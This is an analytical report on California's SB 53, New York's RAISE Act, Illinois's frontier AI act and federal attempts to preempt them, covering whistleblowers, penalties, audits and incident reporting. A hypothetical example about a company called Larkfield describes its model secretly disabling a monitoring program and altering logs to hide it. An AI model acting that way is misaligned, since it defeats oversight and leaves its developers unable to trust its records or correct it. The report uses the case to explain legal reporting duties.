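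SB 53 protects other employees mainly through an existing law. California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a violation of law, and SB 53 makes it a violation for a large developer to depart from its own framework. An engineer outside the safety team who sees the company skip a promised test is therefore protected when reporting it. This fills the gap in whistleblower law that the governor's working group had identified. If the company had kept all its promises, the engineer would not be protected for reporting a belief that the model was dangerous. Contractors and outside evaluators have no protection under either law, even though companies often hire them to look for dangerous behavior.

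Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting problems. They must send monthly updates to whoever made a report and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except with any officer or director accused in the report.

Critics disagree about whether these protections are too strong or too weak. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to an action such as a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it had independent reasons. A court must grant suitable temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the rules, and the order stays in force during an appeal. *More on SB 53* calls this a "layoff shield" that employees with weak claims could exploit. The law lets a company dismiss someone for unrelated conduct during the case, but an economic layoff isn't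 conduct, so the complaint has some merit.

*California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that the law defines a covered employee too narrowly and that the lack of compensatory and punitive damages will prolong litigation. The law's whistleblower section doesn't mention damages, but it leaves remedies under other laws in place, and LawAI expects that a successful whistleblower could recover damages. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a large developer.

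### False statements and penalties

The law bans frontier developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk their models pose or how they manage that risk. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

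The ban applies to interviews and blog posts as well as official documents, so it might encourage companies to say less. One commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary posted online after the signing, thought companies would be safest saying nothing. Another replied that large developers must publish their frameworks and risk assessments anyway. That addresses the concern for the required documents, but an executive deciding whether to discuss catastrophic risk on a podcast still has a little more reason to decline, though the good-faith exception keeps the effect small.

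The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation would have been at least $10 million, a tenth of the smallest training budget that bill covered. The trade groups called the $1 million maximum excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes, which the final law does not provide.

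The act's penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that hides a critical safety incident breaks the law, but the act sets no fine for it. Members of the public cannot sue under these provisions, although an employee can sue over retaliation.

### One model's life under the law

Of SB 53's requirements, only the transparency report is tied to a model's release. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the law as focused on the deployment stage, which is fair by comparison with SB 1047, a bill that would have required safeguards before training began.

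| Duty | Who bears it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | Large developers | From the start of training |
| Summarize risks from internal use for the state | Large developers | Before and after release |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Before and after release |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | From the start of training |
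| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers | From the start of training |
| Publish a basic transparency report | All frontier developers | At release |
| Add summaries of risk assessments to it | Large developers | At release |

A hypothetical company, Larkfield, has revenue of $400 million in 2025 and $700 million in 2026. While it is only buying chips and gathering data for its first frontier model, it has no duties under the law. On October 5, 2026, it starts training the model, intending to use 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and becomes a frontier developer. It must now tell its covered employees about their rights and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. It does not need a framework yet, because its 2025 revenue was under $500 million.

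On January 1, 2027, Larkfield becomes a large developer because of its 2026 revenue. The statute has no grace period, so Larkfield needs a published framework immediately. In its framework, Larkfield promises that before each model's release, an outside laboratory will test whether the model can help with biological weapons.

Training ends on February 12, and on March 1 Larkfield's engineers begin using the model to write code. On April 20 they discover that it has been altering logs to hide that it switched off a monitoring program. Larkfield concludes that this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, so it must report the incident by May 5, even though no customer has used the model. Around June 1 Larkfield sends the state its first summary of the risks it has found in internal use. It then gives the model to the outside laboratory, a step that does not count as deployment.

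Larkfield releases the model on July 15 and must publish its transparency report by then. If the laboratory found that the model gives dangerous help with pathogens, Larkfield must summarize that finding, but Larkfield may still release the model unless its own framework forbids it. On August 10, Larkfield decides to stop using outside laboratories. It has until September 9 to publish the revised framework and its reasons for the change.

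Larkfield might have had nothing to report if it had caught the model tampering with logs in November 2026. The statute defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a model halfway to that total is arguably not a frontier model yet, even though its maker is already a frontier developer. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

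### Does it only make voluntary promises binding?

Larkfield did not need a license to train its model or approval to release it. SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk. As Stanford Law School's essay stresses, it also does not define an adequate assessment or prohibit the release of a model that fails one. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports but has no clear power to make a company change its conduct. The attorney general can seek a penalty after a violation, but the act has no provision like SB 1047's for a court order against a dangerous release.

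The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law would let a company publish a framework for doing essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considered them unimportant. A company that had promised more could drop the promise by publishing a new version. Nobody checks systematically whether companies comply, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law also doesn't require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already on the market. ARI still called SB 53 a good first step, but opposed making the same rules the national standard.

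The legislature conceded part of this in its findings, which state that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice". Anthropic, the only large developer to support the bill openly, thought that was a reason to pass it. In a letter that the committee printed, the company argued that without a legal duty, developers of increasingly powerful models would face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. The law also applies to companies that had promised little. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran 2025) gives the example of xAI, which critics had faulted for opaque safety testing.

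Another defense of the law is that the state does not yet know enough to write good standards. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later rules while letting companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices. Starting in January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

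These replies show that a company can no longer quietly ignore its framework, and that an employee who notices a breach can report it. They do much less to answer the complaint that the promises are weak. The law even gives a cautious lawyer a reason to weaken them, since a company that commits to a specific test can be in breach if it skips the test, while a company that promises to "consider appropriate testing" almost never can. The main pressure for stronger promises is public criticism, which works only on companies that care about it.

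## December 2025 to July 2026: the laws of New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed California's SB 53. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored it as the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The bill initially resembled California's vetoed SB 1047 more than SB 53, but by March 2026 most of its text came from SB 53. Illinois then used the same text and added a requirement for an outside audit, which California's legislature had dropped from SB 53.

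### The bill New York passed in June 2025

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, the same two tests as SB 1047. It also covered smaller models trained on a frontier model's output until they had similar abilities ("knowledge distillation"), if that training cost more than $5 million. But the duties applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a startup that had spent only $6 million distilling a rival's model would have had none.

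Before deploying a model, the developer would have had to adopt and publish a safety protocol, record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and put appropriate safeguards in place. It could not have deployed a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or a crime the model committed without meaningful human intervention. The ban would also have covered the company's own use of the model, except for training, development and evaluation.

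The attorney general could have sought court orders and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Unlike SB 1047, the bill did not require a shutdown switch or an annual audit. CSIS reports that an early version required outside evaluation and met fierce opposition. The text that passed in June no longer included that requirement.

### What Governor Hochul signed in December

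Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with California's wording, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), but legislators negotiated some stronger measures back in. She signed the bill on December 19, 2025, a week after President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

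The text she signed was still the June bill. A New York governor can approve a bill on the understanding that the legislature will later amend it. Davis Polk, a law firm, describes the agreed amendments as a condition of Hochul's approval. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* pointed out that the negotiated version was not law until those amendments passed.

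Lawmakers introduced the amendments the day before the 2026 session opened, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* shows that the Senate passed them on January 28 and the Assembly on March 11, and that Hochul signed them on March 27.

The June bill was to take effect on March 19, 2026, the 90th day after it became law on December 19. The amendments changed the date to January 1, 2027, but Hochul signed them eight days after the original date. Read literally, New York's statute therefore banned unreasonably risky frontier models for about a week.

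### What the 2026 amendments changed

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repealed the June text and replaced it with a new article. The new article dropped the ban on deploying dangerous models, the duty to put safeguards in place, the requirement to keep records that allow tests to be repeated, the clause on distilled models and the attorney general's express power to seek court orders. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* calls the loss of the deployment ban perhaps the most significant change.

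In return, New York adopted California's duties on frameworks, release reports and internal use. The basic duties now also apply to smaller frontier developers. The June bill would have exempted those that had spent less than $100 million. The casualty threshold fell from 100 people to more than 50.

The amendments also narrowed the list of incidents that developers must report, though they kept the 72-hour deadline. Under the June version, a developer would have had to report stolen model weights, a serious failure of its controls or unauthorized use of a model if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. New York now uses California's four categories, so the theft of weights is reportable only if it leads to death or injury.

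New York's amended act does not make developers liable for cyberattacks and other destructive events their systems enable, although Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that they "will be liable" for them. The act penalizes the same failures as California's law, and private parties can't sue under the New York act.

### What New York has that California lacks

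A developer in New York must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of concluding that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it has. California allows 15 days from discovery. Larkfield, the hypothetical company whose engineers found their model altering logs on April 20, 2027, had until May 5 to tell California. If the model also operated in New York, Larkfield would have to report there by April 23. Delaying a formal conclusion wouldn't extend the deadline, because the 72 hours start once the company has enough information for a reasonable belief. Like California, New York lets a company amend its report later.

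New York also puts a regulator in charge of its act, a new office inside the Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department as a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. California's Office of Emergency Services mainly receives reports, while New York's office can write rules to carry out the act. It "may consider" further reporting or publication requirements, such as requiring companies to send it their frameworks or give more information after an incident. That power probably doesn't extend to requiring outside audits or banning the release of a model, since both go well beyond reporting and publication.

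From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with the office. The statement names the company's contacts and major owners, down to a 5 percent stake if the company is privately held. The company must renew it at least every two years. Large developers also share the cost of running the program. The filing requirement is closer to registration than to a license, because the act gives the office no power to refuse a statement on the ground that a model is dangerous.

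The office must publish a list of the large developers that have filed, so outsiders would have to guess less about which companies are covered than they do under California's law. But a company that wrongly believes it falls below the threshold won't appear on the list.

Davis Wright Tremaine says the department has broad enforcement authority, but the department itself can impose only limited penalties. After a hearing, it can charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement, plus any unpaid assessments. Only the attorney general can seek the larger penalties, which reach $3 million for repeat violations, three times California's maximum. The act does not specify whether a violation counts as "subsequent" only after a court has ruled on an earlier one.

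New York's act has no whistleblower protections of its own, so an employee who reports that a company has broken its framework must rely on other laws.

### Illinois adds an outside audit

Illinois's law began as Senate Bill 315. After replacing the bill's entire text, the Senate passed it on May 21, 2026, and the General Assembly gave final approval on May 29, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology policy. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers* reported that lawmakers modeled it on the California and New York laws to promote a national standard, and that both chambers passed it almost unanimously.

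OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper. Two years earlier, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, arguing that federal agencies should handle weapons risks. Illinois regulates the same risks but does not ban the release of any model.

Most of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers must then publish release reports, send summaries of internal-use risks to the state, and report incidents within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Large developers must file a disclosure statement much like New York's, but renew it every year. The duty to publish and follow a framework starts on January 1, 2028.

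The audit duty starts on the same day or 90 days after a company first becomes a large developer, whichever is later. Each year the company must hire an outside auditor to check its compliance with the section of the act on frameworks, release reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. The auditor must have access to staff or contractors with expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings.

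The company must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state can ask for access to the report, but the company may still redact it.

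The audit systematically checks whether companies keep their promises, a check that SB 53 lacks. If Larkfield promised to have an outside laboratory test every model and skipped a test, an auditor who read its records should notice. The audit is much less useful against weak promises, because the auditor judges whether the company complied rather than whether its models are safe.

The auditor's independence is also limited. The company chooses and pays the auditor, and the act doesn't require it to change auditors, so an auditor that wants next year's contract has some reason to be lenient. The act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but doesn't set any for frontier AI.

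Illinois's frontier act, like California's, protects whistleblowers who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. The state's general whistleblower law also protects any employee who reports a violation of the act in good faith, or who tells a government agency or a supervisor about a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. An Illinois engineer outside the safety team could therefore report a dangerous model with legal protection even if the company had kept all its promises. California's laws do not clearly protect such a report.

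### The three laws side by side

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^26 operations; heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same thresholds as California |
| Framework | Large developers describe how they approach ten matters, and must comply | Same ten matters, described "in detail" | Same ten matters as California, from 2028 |
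| Pre-release disclosure | Basic report from all frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | Same as California | Same as California, with the summaries in machine-readable form |
| Internal use | Large developers send risk summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose | Every three months, or on another schedule the state office accepts | Every three months, or on another schedule the state agency accepts |
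| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life or of serious injury | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule |
| Outside checks | Large developers disclose the role of outside evaluators | Same as California | Same disclosure, plus an annual independent audit from 2028 |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every year |
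| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |

### How a federal standard could replace state duties

All three laws have a federal-equivalence provision, which lets a developer meet a state duty by following a comparable federal standard. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes a common procedure:

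1. The responsible state office identifies a federal law, regulation or guidance document with requirements substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter.
2. A developer that wants to use the federal standard declares this to the office.
3. The state then treats the developer as complying with the corresponding state duty for as long as it meets the federal standard.
4. If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it violates state law.

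Because guidance can qualify, the last step could make a voluntary federal standard binding on any company that chose to use it. If the federal standard later became too weak, California and New York would have to withdraw their approval, and Illinois would have to update its guidance.

In California and New York, the provision covers only the reporting of critical safety incidents. A developer would still have to publish its framework and release reports under state law. New York requires the developer to send the state a copy of each federal incident report at the same time as it files the original. California has no such requirement, so its office might never learn of an incident from the company.

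The Illinois provision lets a federal standard replace much more of the state law, because a developer that meets an approved standard counts as complying with "this Act". Morrison Foerster reads this as covering frameworks and audits as well as incident reports. But the federal standard must address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to Illinois's, and it must require independent audits of both risk assessments and incident reporting. Illinois's own audit examines incidents only where they come up in the framework and other documents it covers, so a federal standard would have to go slightly beyond Illinois's audit rule to qualify.

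If Congress required developers to report incidents to a federal agency within ten days, California could accept that in place of its 15-day rule, but New York could hardly treat it as equivalent to its 72-hour rule. Both states could accept a 48-hour federal deadline. Illinois still could not, unless the federal law also required audits.

The wording on approval also differs. California and New York officials "may" approve a federal standard, so they could decline even if one qualified. Illinois officials "shall" approve at least one, but can't until a qualifying standard exists. The June 2026 executive order described by CSIS would be a poor candidate because it set up a voluntary program for giving the government early access to models, rather than rules on reporting incidents.

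Morrison Foerster argues that these provisions make a court less likely to find that a future federal law implicitly preempts the state laws. They should help where the complaint is about duplication, because a developer could file one report instead of several. They would help less if Congress wanted lighter rules than the states have, because state officials could not approve a weaker federal standard and the conflict would remain. The provisions also could not save a state law that Congress expressly overrode.

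### How much of a patchwork is it?

Lawyers who advise AI companies differ in how similar they make the state laws sound. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, write of "an emerging patchwork of state-specific AI laws". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law-firm alert, calls New York's act "another unique state standard". But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory model, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports that California and New York require as identical.

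The framework requirements differ slightly. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten matters, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A vague framework might therefore meet California's requirement but not New York's. A detailed one would meet both, and Illinois's too. A single release report would also satisfy all three states if its risk summaries are machine-readable. One quarterly assessment of internal use could supply the summaries for all three.

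Incident reporting is similar. The states define a critical safety incident in the same words and ask for nearly the same information, so a company can send one report to all three states within 72 hours. California's longer deadline therefore makes little practical difference to a company under all three laws. None of the duties in the table requires something that another state forbids, so a company can comply by following the strictest version of each rule.

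Even with a single program, the company would have separate paperwork. It must register and pay fees in two states, with different renewal periods, and send incident reports to four offices, two of them in Illinois. The California and Illinois laws also require it to provide whistleblower notices and an internal complaints channel. These requirements add work and expense, but they are mostly administrative and fall mainly on large developers.

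The audit is the largest difference, but its effects can spread even if only one state requires it. A company will probably publish one framework for the whole country, so an Illinois auditor who finds that the company broke a promise in it may also have found violations in California and New York, and the attorneys general there can read the published report. Penalties under the three laws also add up. A large developer that reported an incident to none of the three states could owe up to $3 million for first violations, or $7 million if it had done the same before.

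The complaint is stronger as a prediction. New York's office can add reporting rules, and three attorneys general may disagree about when a model's deception shows a "materially increased" risk. If California lowered its compute threshold and the other two states kept theirs, the laws would no longer cover the same models.

More states could pass similar laws. Of the nine states where MultiState had counted developer safety bills in 2025, at least six still had no such law when Pritzker signed the Illinois act. California's SB 1047 remains the clearest example of such a bill failing. Michigan's House Bill 4668 and Massachusetts's Senate Bill 2630 were still pending in June 2026, according to CSIS, which judged the Michigan bill far from final approval. The Michigan bill would require outside audits, as the Illinois act does. The Massachusetts bill would only require developers to disclose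 whether they used outside evaluators.

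## 2025: the attempts in Washington to stop state AI laws

In May 2025, while legislators in California and New York were still debating their frontier bills, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate removed it in July. House Republican leaders tried again that autumn and failed. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to oppose state AI laws with the powers they already had.

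### The ten-year moratorium

The ban was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the president's tax and spending package. Section 43201 of the House version would have stopped states and localities from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. It exempted criminal penalties, laws that mainly removed obstacles to AI, and laws that treated AI like any other technology. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose duties only on AI developers, so the ban would have made them unenforceable.

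The moratorium treated AI development and use alike. Tene (2025), in *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine*, estimated that it would have halted more than 1,000 pending state bills. Few of those bills concerned frontier models, and the ban lost Republican support because it was so broad. According to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025), a few Republicans objected that it would let deepfakes spread, endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights.

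Republicans tied the ban to federal money because of Senate procedure. They were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority but excludes provisions that have no real effect on the federal budget. A plain ban on state laws would have struggled to pass that test, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote it to require states to pause their AI laws if they wanted a share of $500 million in new broadband money. Opponents feared that the wording also put states' existing broadband grants at risk.

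The moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). To save it, Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican critic, agreed to cut it to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. The deal collapsed within about a day. Blackburn, joined by Maria Cantwell and Susan Collins, then led the amendment to strike the whole provision, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). The Senate adopted the amendment early on July 1 by 99 votes to 1.

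That margin overstates the opposition. Democrats were united against the moratorium and the Republican majority was slim, so a few Republican defections were enough to defeat it. Once it was clear that the moratorium would fail, its supporters had little reason to vote to keep it, and Cruz himself voted to remove it.

### The defense bill

In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered attaching a ban on state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. Trump wrote on social media that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, and suggested the defense bill as one way to get it. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress opposing a ban, as Weaver and Cease report in *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity by the Numbers*.

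The leaders never brought agreed wording to a vote. In early December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the defense bill was not the best place for the measure, and the House passed the bill without it on December 10. Trump signed his executive order the next day.

### The order and its litigation task force

The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), objects to state AI laws on three grounds: they create a patchwork that is especially hard on start-ups, some push developers to build "ideological bias" into models, and some regulate conduct beyond the state's borders. The only state law it names is Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination. It also directs two White House advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, which led to the framework of March 2026. The draft was to exempt state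 laws on child safety, data centers and state governments' own use of AI. These exemptions do not cover frontier safety, and they apply only to the proposed federal law, so they do not limit whom the Justice Department may sue.

The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. Pam Bondi created it on January 9, 2026, in a memorandum to Department of Justice staff, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). In *The Coming AI Preemption War*, the law firm Manatt expected California's SB 53 to be among the task force's targets.

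No suit by the task force against California's, New York's or Illinois's frontier law was publicly known by early December 2026. The Justice Department had instead supported xAI, a private company, in two cases about other kinds of state law. In April it joined xAI's challenge to the Colorado act. In August it filed a statement supporting xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

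A Washington Legal Foundation commentary (WLF, 2026) points out that the department faces greater obstacles when it sues alone. A company can show a court what a law costs it, while the federal government has to show that the state is interfering with a federal interest. Frontier laws may also attract fewer plaintiffs, since Anthropic supported SB 53 and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois act. And the main duties in New York and Illinois do not begin until January 2027.

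In November 2026 the Justice Department announced another AI task force, this one to coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

### The Commerce list and the broadband money

The order gave the secretary of commerce until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list had to include at least laws that require models to alter "truthful outputs" and laws that may force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. The frontier laws fit the second category much better than the first, because they consist largely of duties to publish and report, and SB 53 does not regulate a model's answers.

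In a letter led by Representatives Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, some members of Congress asked the department to consider New York's frontier law, the RAISE Act, for its list, arguing that it made the state a "de facto national regulator", S&P Global reported. But the department had not published a list by June 22, according to WLF, and no later publication had been reported by December.

The order required a notice, due the same day, making any state with a listed law ineligible for some federal broadband grants, as far as federal law allowed. The grants come from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42 billion fund that Congress created in 2021. The restriction applied to "non-deployment" money, which is for purposes other than building networks, such as mapping or helping people afford a connection. Up to $21 billion of it remained.

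The notice had not appeared by late September, according to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026). Officials had repeatedly missed their own deadlines for general guidance on the money, and senators from both parties were pressing them to release it. *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Neenan, 2026) reported that earlier that month the agency in charge had assigned some of the money to a new round of network building and said further guidance would not come right away. The delay held up the money for every state, including those with no AI laws.

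In November, California accepted $1.4 billion from the same program but told the Commerce Department that the grant agreement was vague and did not override state laws, according to *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026).

The order also directed every federal agency to consider similar conditions for its discretionary grants. A state that already had an objectionable law could keep its money by promising not to enforce the law during the grant period. Such a promise would greatly weaken SB 53, because a developer could then ignore its own framework without risking a fine. As of June 2026, there was no sign that the administration had withheld money from any state over its AI laws, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story.

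### The tasks for the FCC and the FTC

The order asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcast and internet networks, to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. This was the part of the order aimed most directly at the kind of duties in the frontier laws. The FCC's deadline was 90 days after the Commerce Department published its list, but no list was published, so the deadline never arrived. In June, WLF described the FCC as "in limbo", and by December the FCC was not known to have opened a proceeding.

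The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, was due to issue a policy statement by March 11. It proposed one on July 1 by a vote of 2–0 and took public comments until the end of that month. The proposal is based on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. Consumers expect an AI system to try to give accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers the answers toward some other goal may be deceiving them. If a state law requires the steering, the company cannot obey both laws, so the federal one prevails. FTC (2026) applied this reasoning to Colorado's act, calling such a law "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

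Even if the argument works against Colorado, it is weak against SB 53. A developer might train its model to refuse questions about making pathogens because its safety framework calls for that. But SB 53 lets the company choose its safeguards, and a refusal is not a false answer. The company would also have described its approach in a public document, so it would be hard to call the goal hidden.

### What an executive order can do without a statute

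An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. It can tell government lawyers which cases to bring and agencies which rules to consider, but it does not by itself override state law, so a state law can contradict the administration's policy and still be valid. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had directed state courts to comply with an international court's ruling on the rights of Mexican prisoners. The Court held that his memorandum did not displace Texas's rules on criminal appeals, because neither Congress nor a self-executing treaty had given it that effect. Trump's order is more modest than Bush's memorandum, since it calls on Congress to help create a national standard and requires officials to act "consistent with applicable law".

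The administration therefore needs a federal statute, or a regulation authorized by one, to preempt the state frontier laws. Either could do so through an express provision, by occupying the field, or by conflicting with the state laws.

The House's moratorium would have achieved **express preemption**. Courts would have had to decide only how far its wording reached, so its exemptions for generally applicable laws mattered. No federal statute expressly preempts state rules on frontier AI.

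**Field preemption** applies to nuclear safety. The federal government licenses each reactor and supervises how it is built and run, and in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983) the Supreme Court held that states may not regulate reactor safety. The Court still let California block new plants until there was a way to dispose of their waste, because the state's reasons were economic. Frontier AI has no comparable federal system. Trump's early-access program of June 2026 is voluntary and doesn't cover most of the subject.

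**Conflict preemption** would arise if a federal statute prohibited publishing something that California required companies to publish. SB 53 mostly avoids this by letting companies redact their documents to comply with federal law. A state law can also be preempted if it obstructs a federal purpose. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that an injured driver could not sue Honda under state law for leaving out an airbag. A federal safety regulation had deliberately let carmakers choose among airbags and other restraints so that they would introduce a mix, and allowing the suit would have removed that choice.

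*Geier* is the most useful of these cases for the administration because it shows that a federal decision to leave companies a choice can override state law, but that decision was part of a binding regulation. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Court allowed a state-law claim over a boat engine without a propeller guard, even though the Coast Guard had studied such guards and decided not to require them. Federal policy on frontier models looks much more like the Coast Guard's decision, because Congress has not passed a law on the subject or told an agency to settle it. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Court also rejected the idea that federal officials' enforcement priorities are enough to preempt a state law.

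The FCC also needs authority from Congress to override state law. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the agency could not override state rules on telephone companies' accounting without that authority. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation* cites a 2016 case in which an appeals court overturned the FCC's attempt to preempt two states' restrictions on city-run broadband. The FCC's authority over the networks people use to reach AI models does not necessarily extend to how a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities.

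The FTC has a stronger case for preemption, because Congress did give it power over deceptive practices. However, the law firm Steptoe, in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, notes that the commission framed its proposal as guidance rather than a rule. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to a similar claim by the Food and Drug Administration, which had said in the introduction to a regulation that its rules on drug labels preempted state lawsuits. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) told the FTC that it could not preempt state AI laws that Congress had left in place. Even so, a developer that fears an FTC investigation might change its behavior before any court rules.

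### The limits on grant conditions

The federal government can often use funding to get states to do what it could not order them to do. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld 5 percent of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. The Court said that the spending must serve the general welfare, and that any condition on it must be clear enough for states to know what they are accepting, be related to the purpose of the program, and not require states to violate the Constitution. It added that the threat of losing enough money could amount to compulsion.

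The Court found such a threat in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). The Affordable Care Act let the federal government cut off all of a state's Medicaid money, including its existing funding, if the state refused to expand the program. That could have cost a state more than 10 percent of its budget, while the sum at stake in *Dole* was less than half of one percent of South Dakota's. The Court held that the government could withhold only the money for the expansion.

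The broadband condition would probably not count as compulsion. If the $21 billion were divided equally among the 56 states and territories in the program, each would receive a one-time payment of $375 million. That is about a tenth of one percent of California's annual budget, which exceeds $300 billion.

The states have better arguments on the other limits. Congress holds the spending power, and an agency can add only the conditions that a statute permits. The 2021 law lets the agency approve any use of the money it considers necessary for the program's goals, but that power does not obviously extend to rejecting a state because of its AI laws. Congress also created the program four years before the order, when no state could have known that an AI safety law might cost it money.

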